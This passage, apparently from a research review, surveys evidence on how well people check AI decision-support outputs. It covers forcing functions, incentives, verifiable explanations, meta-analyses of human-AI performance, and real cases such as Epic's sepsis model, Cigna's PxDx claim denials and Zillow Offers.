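The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues had physicians and final-year medical students answer either before or after seeing the AI's answer, with 24 people in each group. Answering first made no difference to accuracy over all 40 recordings. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In groups this small, a gap that wide in a single block would arise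 by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that answering first does harm.

In both experiments, forcing failed to raise overall accuracy, and wrong advice left people less accurate than they would have been alone. Forcing helped people correct the AI's mistakes in only one of them, perhaps because the tasks differed. Someone who had already noticed the potatoes on a plate could see that the AI's list left them out. But a physician who had heard a murmur saw the word "normal" beside two pictures of the sound, with nothing to show whether the physician or the AI was mistaken. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves. If so, answering first may have backfired by making every disagreement obvious.

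Having reviewers give their own answer first may be more useful when that answer is a number, because they can then see how far it is from the software's. Lay people judging loans did best when they estimated the risk first. The intensive-care physicians who stopped most of the dangerous doses had also chosen their own doses beforehand, although that experiment had no comparison group. But using numbers doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into their judgments.

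Answering first also takes as long as judging every case unaided, which may use up most of the time the software was supposed to save. A 30-second wait per file would add 20 minutes to the work of a loan officer with 40 files.

### Making a check worth the effort

People may accept wrong outputs because checking them seems like too much work. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea on 731 lay people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

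Showing participants the route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle unaided took much more work than following a line. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because tracing them was tedious. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject errors they can plainly see. The color change isn't a practical remedy, because software that could detect the crossing would not have suggested the route.

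Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the trade-off into a formula. A person who cares only about the payoff will accept the AI's answer if

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

where the reward is for a right answer and the penalty is for a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, the reward and penalty are worth 10 each, and the effort of working alone costs 3. The last term is 0.15, so the reviewer will accept any answer with at least a 65% chance of being right. If the reward and penalty rise to 100 each, the threshold rises to 78.5%. Someone who understands the odds perfectly can therefore still rely too much on the software.

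Holstein and colleagues tried to correct this by paying people to work independently. They gave 180 lay participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and could accept that answer or choose their own. One group earned 6p for each right answer. The other two earned 3p for each right answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen it themselves. The bonus was 3p on every image for one of these groups, and 6p only on images where the AI had low confidence for the other.

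| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image mainly led people to pursue the bonus. Some admitted choosing to "solve" an image for the extra money when they already agreed with the AI. The targeted bonus seems to have directed effort where it was useful, but participants found the work more demanding and finished fewer images. They classified about 15 images correctly in five minutes, compared with about 16 for people without a bonus. They also accepted the AI's answer less often on images where it usually does better than people.

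The fall in acceptance is far too large to be chance, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the gain as highly significant, yet it was only a quarter of a standard deviation on the images where people usually beat the AI, and groups of 60 people often differ by that much by chance.

### Outputs that a user can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the answer. A person can check a route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, and can check that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading a highlighted sentence from a reliable source. Highlighted praise in a film review does not show that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to condemn the film.

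If verification is cheap and certain, even a poor system can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers the person can always check. The person accepts the AI's right answers and solves the other cases alone, which gives an accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, which may have influenced borderline cases. A later experiment with circuit boards fits their argument that explanations help when people can use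 them to check the answer, since workers with a heatmap could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing.

A risk score fails Fok and Weld's test because the explanation doesn't let the user verify it. Suppose the screen shows a 30% risk of default and gives high debt as the main reason. A loan officer can check the debt against the file and agree that it is a bad sign, but can't tell from this whether the risk is 30% or 15%. Whether that one borrower defaults won't show which figure was right either. Fok and Weld would therefore judge loan officers by whether they followed the system or their own judgment, whichever was more likely to be right given the information available at the time.

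Fok and Weld also class apartment prices as unverifiable, but they were considering explanations that list each feature's contribution. Recent sales can give a buyer a better check. If three nearly identical flats in the same building sold last month for about $400,000, an estimate of $520,000 needs a very good reason. The sales are evidence about the price rather than the model, so they are useful even if the AVM never used them. However, unusual homes, where a buyer most needs a check, have few close matches.

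Finding a flaw also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. An AVM that counts two bathrooms in a three-bathroom house may still estimate its value accurately if another error offsets the miscount.

### Evidence for and against each answer

An explanation that supports only the recommended answer can leave out what a person needs to compare it with the alternatives. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. Seeing a route to one exit doesn't let a person check that the exit is the nearest, but seeing the shortest route to each of the three would.

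In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that users pick a possible answer and the software show them the evidence for and against it, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation must make a very large number of decisions.

*From Evidence to Decision* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on house prices. Participants judged how likely a house was to be in the low, medium or high price range. For each range, the display showed supporting features in blue and opposing features in red. The strength of each feature is its weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more common the feature is among houses in that range than among other houses. In an invented example, 40% of low-priced houses and 10% of other houses have a poor kitchen, so a poor kitchen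 adds ln(0.40 / 0.10), or about 1.4, in favour of "low".

People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model than people who saw a recommendation, but they also rejected correct answers slightly more often. The design worked reasonably well for lay users, but their task was easier than valuation because an estimate can be tens of thousands of dollars wrong and still fall in the right range. All the evidence also comes from one model and one set of records, so a wrong floor area would distort the case for all three ranges.

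*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool that Le's group built for skin cancer. It shows evidence for and against several possible diagnoses of a photographed patch of skin. The paper presents a working demonstration, which is not evidence that dermatologists catch more errors with the tool. Busy clinicians also may not want it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It suggests the approach for experts with time to explore the options.

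### Choosing better examples

People can sometimes spot an error by comparing a case with others. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested which examples help most when the user knows nothing about the subject. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. A model had misread half of the 36 digits. Each digit appeared beside three examples of the number the model had predicted.

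One group saw the examples that the model treated as most similar to the digit. These can hide a mistake, because if the model misreads a badly written 4 as a 6, the closest examples may be badly written 6s that look just like it. The other group saw more typical examples of the predicted number, which made a mismatch easier to see.

| | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| How correct wrong predictions seemed (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
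| How correct right predictions seemed (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judged correctly whether the model was right | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

This remedy has unusually few drawbacks, since people became faster and hardly doubted correct predictions any more than before. But the improvement was modest, and digits are an easy case because every 4 is supposed to look like other 4s. Patients with sepsis don't all look alike, and a house price has no typical example, so an AVM would need something closer to the adjusted sales in *Comparables XAI*.

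### Showing uncertainty

In the meal experiment, participants who were warned whenever the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. The warning, such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion", could have shown them where to look harder. Showing the spread of a model's rent predictions had also failed to make people more cautious.

The way a system words its answers may affect how much people rely on them. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on people's reliance on generative AI and reported that first-person statements of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", help reduce overreliance. These take almost no time to read. But a chatbot that sounds unsure about everything would not help users choose which answers to check, and one that states a wrong answer confidently would still mislead them.

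The confidence figures that make people most accurate may not match the AI's actual confidence. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues to simulate how people respond to different confidence figures. In the simulation, showing figures that differed from the AI's own confidence raised people's accuracy at recognising sarcasm from 72.2% to 73.3%. For a similarly small gain, a hospital would have to show its physicians numbers it knew to be misleading, and physicians who found out might reasonably ignore the numbers altogether.

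### Asking a person about only some cases

Designers can also use the model's confidence to choose which cases a person reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 50 errors, a reviewer who caught 60% of wrong outputs and overrode 10% of right ones lowered accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. Now suppose the reviewer sees only the 100 cases where the model is least confident, and these contain 25 of the errors. The reviewer corrects 15 outputs and wrongly overrides seven or eight, so accuracy rises to about 95.8% with a tenth as many reviews. But no one reviews the cases containing the other 25 errors, and the reviewer may catch fewer than 60% of the errors in cases that are hard for people as well as the model.

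Gao and colleagues developed a method that determines case by case whether a person's help is worth the effort. It estimates the likely error of each option, adds a penalty for any extra human work, and picks the option with the lowest total. They tested it on house-price estimates that lay people made in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. The options were to use the person's first guess, use either of two AI estimates, or show the person AI advice and ask for a revised estimate.

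Always using the better AI model gave an average error of 13.35%. Choosing case by case reduced it to 10.53% when revisions carried no penalty, and even then the method selected a revision in only 2.8% of cases. When each revision carried a penalty equal to ten percentage points of error, or $20,000 on a $200,000 house, the method never selected one, and the error was still only 10.56%.

Almost all of the improvement came from choosing well between the first guess and the two AI estimates. The calculation leaves out the work of making the first guess. A lender using this method would need fewer second reviews, but someone would still have to make a first guess for every house. The study also simulated the revisions from lay people's past behaviour, so the result may not hold for appraisers, who could inspect the house or look up other sales.

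The same method gave a different result for professionals when Gao and colleagues reanalysed assessments by 159 radiologists, who had judged chest X-rays both with and without AI. The table shows how often the method used a radiologist's judgement for two kinds of finding. The cost is in the same units as the average gap between the stated probability and the reference answer (0 or 1).

| Cost of consulting a radiologist | Cloudy areas in the lungs | Abnormal heart or central chest |
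|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

Consulting radiologists at no cost raised the average score for cloudy areas from 0.697, the AI's score alone, to 0.795. For an abnormal heart or central chest, the score was 0.768 with or without them.

The method seems to have stopped consulting radiologists about cloudy areas too soon. With a penalty of 0.05 per consultation, its score after penalties was 0.716. If it had kept consulting them on 94% of the images, the score would have been 0.795 − 0.05 × 0.94, or about 0.748. The test used only 65 X-rays, so these figures are uncertain. A hospital that made the same mistake would probably not notice unless it kept sending radiologists a random sample of the images that the method didn't refer to them.

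## Pooled results across experiments

Many experiments on human review are small, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis averages their results. To compare results measured in dollars, points and percentages, researchers use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A common version, Hedges' *g*, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If radiologists' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 would mean a difference of 2 percentage points.

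### People with a model, and each alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

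| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

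People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is strict because it assumes that someone knows beforehand which would do better. A hospital that must keep a physician in charge may care more about the comparison with people alone. However, the estimated benefit over people alone may be too high, because statistical tests in the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* suggested that journals favoured experiments in which the AI helped people. The tests found no such sign for the stricter comparison.

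People working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone mainly on tasks where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, so to reach 90% they must have corrected at least 17 of those errors, or 63%.

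The pattern also fits the break-even condition, since a model that is better than its reviewers tends to make fewer errors for them to catch. Reviewers may also stop looking for those errors. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can make people less likely to correct its mistakes. They also found that synergy can survive some automation bias if people and the AI tend to be wrong about different cases.

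The average effect of −0.23 poorly predicts the effect at any particular hospital or bank, because an estimated 97.7% of the variation among effects came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average effect also mostly reflects typical performance, and the preprint points out that preventing a few extremely harmful errors may still justify human review.

Newer systems have not clearly changed the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have suggested that people were getting better at using AI. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new, and found much the same pattern as before. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better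 alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

Only 171 of those effects could contribute to the second figure, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Medical research has a similar gap. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, so its averages may not apply to a sepsis score or an AVM.

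### What explanations add

The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined the question more directly by pooling 33 studies from 27 articles. People who saw predictions with explanations did much better than people without any AI (a pooled effect of 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw the predictions alone (0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions.

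Even 0.09 may be too high, because the studies with a higher risk of bias found larger benefits from explanations. Haag rated each study for methods that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after assignment. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a non-significant 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in those with a low risk. The more reliable studies are therefore compatible with a small average benefit or none, but not with a large one.

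No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant on its own, but the differences between the types could easily have been due to chance, and the interval for counterfactual explanations was wide enough to include 0.11.

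Haag included only classification tasks, in which each answer is right or wrong. The analysis therefore excludes experiments in which people estimate house prices, and its averages are not evidence for or against the benefits that some of those experiments found. Haag also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same even if people catch fewer errors.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, even though the explanation raised their confidence.

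Haag's analysis excluded experiments in which the same people work both with and without the AI, a design used in many medical experiments. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, each with at least 30 participants. They counted results instead of pooling them. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Such a count can mislead because a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. The tally is compatible with Haag's small average benefit.

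Jackson and colleagues also found mixed results when the AI was wrong. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the wrong advice. In two others, they lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, which is the desired effect. Nine studies found that AI improved experts' and non-experts' performance about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts tended to accept less of the AI's advice, which protects them from its mistakes but also reduces how much they benefit from it.

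Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Twelve used simulated AI, and only one tracked how clinicians' decisions changed over time.

### Learning whether the answer was right

People who never learn the right answers have little chance to discover when an AI is unreliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded which experiments in the 2024 analysis's 74 papers gave outcome feedback. The table compares people using the AI with whichever did better, people alone or the AI alone.

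| Experiments | Effects | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The result makes sense because a user who learns the sale price after each estimate may notice that an automated valuation model (AVM) is usually too high when its explanation shows bathrooms adding a lot to the estimate. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

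The evidence is still weak. The estimate for explanations with feedback is positive, but its interval includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. The supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint shows that just four papers combined feedback with explanations, in tasks that included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, classifying product reviews, answering law-school admission questions and sorting pictures of leaves and livers. Berger and colleagues checked their result against the other factors in the 2024 analysis, one at a time, and its direction did not change. But with only four papers, such checks cannot rule out every other cause.

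Two experiments outside this set suggest that feedback can fail or do harm. Feedback lowered people's scores in Green and Chen's loan experiment, and it did not stop the doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues from believing in worthless labels. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that noisy or delayed feedback can obstruct learning, and a single default is very noisy evidence about whether a borrower's risk was 30%.

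In three studies with suitable data, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. Learning to agree with a good model makes people more accurate, but it does not necessarily teach them to recognise the model's mistakes.

Many reviewers could not get prompt feedback. A physician who uses an estimate of a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease has to wait up to a decade to learn whether the patient developed it. By then the patient may have moved away and the clinic may have replaced the calculator. None of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, even in experiments where the researchers knew the right answers.

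For an unsold home, users may never learn whether the estimate was accurate. A lender who uses an automated valuation model (AVM) to refinance a mortgage does not learn what the house would have sold for that day. If the owner sells three years later, the price will also reflect changes in the market and any renovations. Zillow's estimates are much less accurate for homes off the market, so someone who learned only from listed homes would probably trust estimates for unlisted homes too much.

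A lender could instead have loan officers practise on last year's sales, estimating each price with the AVM's help before seeing the real one. A clinic could use old records to practise estimating ten-year risks, but these would reflect the treatments of a decade ago. It is also unclear how long the benefits of practice would last, since most of the effects in the reanalysis came from single-session experiments.

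### Could participants have known better?

An experiment can make people look worse at reviewing a system's output than they are if it leaves out information they need. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. This standard could apply to the tasks in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions.

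One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people use a model's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights. To simplify it, suppose the model is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of delay is right 80% of the time. If only a tenth are delayed, it is right 31% of the time, because false alarms outnumber correct warnings. Participants who don't know how common delays are cannot tell whether to believe the prediction. If they follow it and it is wrong, researchers may record overreliance without having shown that anyone reasoned badly.

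Participants also need to know how researchers will score their answers. Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly used the same scoring rule to pay people and to judge them. Fourteen paid everyone a flat rate, which gives participants a good reason to hurry because careless answers earn as much as careful ones.

This objection does not affect comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If clinicians make more mistakes with a biased model than without one, the model caused the difference, whatever the clinicians knew about it. Haag's estimate of what explanations add is also unaffected, to the extent that the original experiments assigned people at random. The finding that people with an AI often do worse than the AI alone still holds as a description of what happened. But the objection undermines the conclusion that these people were biased or too trusting, and the prediction that they would do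 just as badly if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

Hullman and colleagues also warn researchers not to assume that participants' domain knowledge will supply information the experiment leaves out, because the experiment would then partly test whether people's beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. For human review, however, this is often worth testing, because hospitals count on physicians to know things that are not on the screen. Such an experiment cannot show by itself whether a physician who missed an error lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Asking physicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as Hullman and colleagues suggest, helps to distinguish these explanations.

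Reviewers at work often lack the same information that participants in these experiments lacked. A loan officer, for example, may not know how often an automated valuation model is badly wrong about houses like the one in the file. The experiments may therefore predict that officer's performance quite well, even if they do not show that the officer is using poor judgment. Feedback could supply some of the missing information, but Hullman and colleagues note that people need many cases because they learn little from each one. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the median number of cases was 30.

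## Records from hospitals, lenders and the housing market

Outside experiments, decision-support systems make unplanned mistakes, and reviewers must consider real patients, money and colleagues. Records of these systems can show whether anyone noticed an error, who noticed it and how long that took. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because an organisation that installs new software often changes other things too, and there may be no record of what the right decision would have been.

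### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs receive extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

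Someone reading one score at a time would miss this. In an invented example, two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and will need $12,000 of care next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will receive $7,000 of care. The software gives the second patient a lower score, and a year later the bills match its prediction. A doctor who checked the inputs would find no errors, and a feature attribution would accurately list "few past visits" as a reason for the low score. The doctor would trust the software more after seeing that its prediction was correct.

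A doctor who knew the second patient well might still think the score too low, but this would look like an ordinary error, because every scoring system rates some patients too low. To find the pattern, someone had to compare the two groups across many patients, checking their scores against a separate measure of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. Suspecting a problem took much less work. Anyone who knew that the score predicted cost, and that some patients have trouble getting care, could have objected before seeing any scores.

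### Epic's sepsis model before and after 2021

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues at a university hospital that used the model. They studied 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

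*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom) reports that a sepsis prediction model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model missed about two thirds of patients with sepsis. At these rates, 1,000 hospital stays would include about 70 cases of sepsis and nearly 200 alerts, about 23 of them correct.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and wasn't wrong. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

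The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a correct alert could follow a physician's own order for them and add nothing. Staff could see that most alerts were false, but they were much less likely to notice that the model was missing two thirds of cases, because a missed case produces no alert.

One hospital's figures are also a poor guide to another's. A later study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

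Epic released the second version in 2022, with a new type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 2026 on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The ranges below run from the worst health system to the best.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the patient with sepsis higher | 65–84% of pairs | 82–92% of pairs |
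| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Unlike the old version, it also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system. Staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began so early that the model had no reliable score for them.

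These results may overstate the accuracy of both versions. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert could also prompt clinicians to place those orders, and it would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

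More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the critical study. Nurses at those hospitals may have no way of knowing that the maker has replaced the model whose alerts they are reviewing.

### Who watches after the launch

Independent evaluations of such products are slow to appear. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models, including a deterioration score and a prediction of which patients will return within 30 days. TechTarget reports that the review covered 22 studies, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and that nobody had systematically evaluated the tools' performance in use before.

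Records are even sparser for medical AI in general. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. A device without such a study may still be accurate, but a physician who assumes that someone has checked whether it helps patients will usually be wrong.

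In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked for published evidence on how hospitals monitor AI after development. Only some of the 18 studies they found followed a system in live use, and those came mostly from radiology departments in rich countries. Monitoring was more useful where somebody had the job of acting on the results. The review left out hospitals' internal reports and vendors' documents, which might describe much of the routine monitoring.

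In a review of 12 clinical AI projects, nearly all had involved clinicians during development, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Such arrangements may still have existed, because researchers who write up the development of a model may not describe what the hospital did afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, concludes that human oversight vanishes when software goes live, which is a broader claim than the finding supports.

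There is better evidence that clinicians stop using a tool when they are busy or tired. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a system that gives emergency physicians suggestions from several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Physicians' use of it fell from 68% to 30% during the study, and the odds that a physician would open it dropped by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later.

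Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, so bad advice was probably not why physicians used the system less. Yesil attributes the lower use late in shifts to fatigue, but physicians may also have a fuller waiting room or fewer new patients to assess by then. Use may have declined over the four weeks because the novelty wore off. Physicians were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they seem to have used it where they thought it was worth the time.

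Laboratory experiments rarely capture this behaviour because they show every participant the output. Physicians can't be misled by a suggestion they never open, but some software, such as a sepsis alert, shows its output automatically. A physician who is too busy in the eighth hour of a shift to open a helpful tool is unlikely to spend longer checking an alert that interrupts their work.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

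Review can also be too fast to find anything. The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. It uses matching rules rather than a predictive model, but a doctor still signs the refusals. Doctors could reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. In two months of 2022, they refused to pay 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets that ProPublica obtained.

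Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes. It later objected that the refusals concerned payment and did not deny anyone care, but ProPublica says its article had already made that distinction. When patients sued, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, as InsuranceNewsNet reports in *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

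The two accounts differ on whether the system was fair, but they have similar implications for the doctors' review. If a refusal depends only on whether two codes match, a computer can check that and the doctor's signature adds nothing. But if it depends on whether the patient needed the test, a doctor would have to read the file, which takes more than a second. The spreadsheets do not show how many refusals were wrong, only that Cigna's doctors were not in a position to find out.

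### Zillow buys on its own estimates

When an AVM's estimate is wrong, most of its users do not bear the loss. Zillow became an exception in 2018, when it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes to renovate and resell within months. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the business. Its third-quarter results included a $304 million write-down because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the fourth quarter, and it later reported a loss of $881 million for the business in 2021.

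Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. In his account, the model failed at a task that may have been too hard for anyone. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged instead that managers had made the offers worse by overriding the model with "overlays", which raised offers above the model's prices so that the company could buy more homes.

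The model and the overlay could both have contributed to Zillow's loss, and the size of the loss doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose the model valued a house at $400,000, Zillow paid $420,000 after the overlay, and the house resold for $390,000. The model would account for $10,000 of the loss and the overlay for $20,000. Dividing the whole loss this way would require the same three figures for thousands of homes, along with renovation costs.

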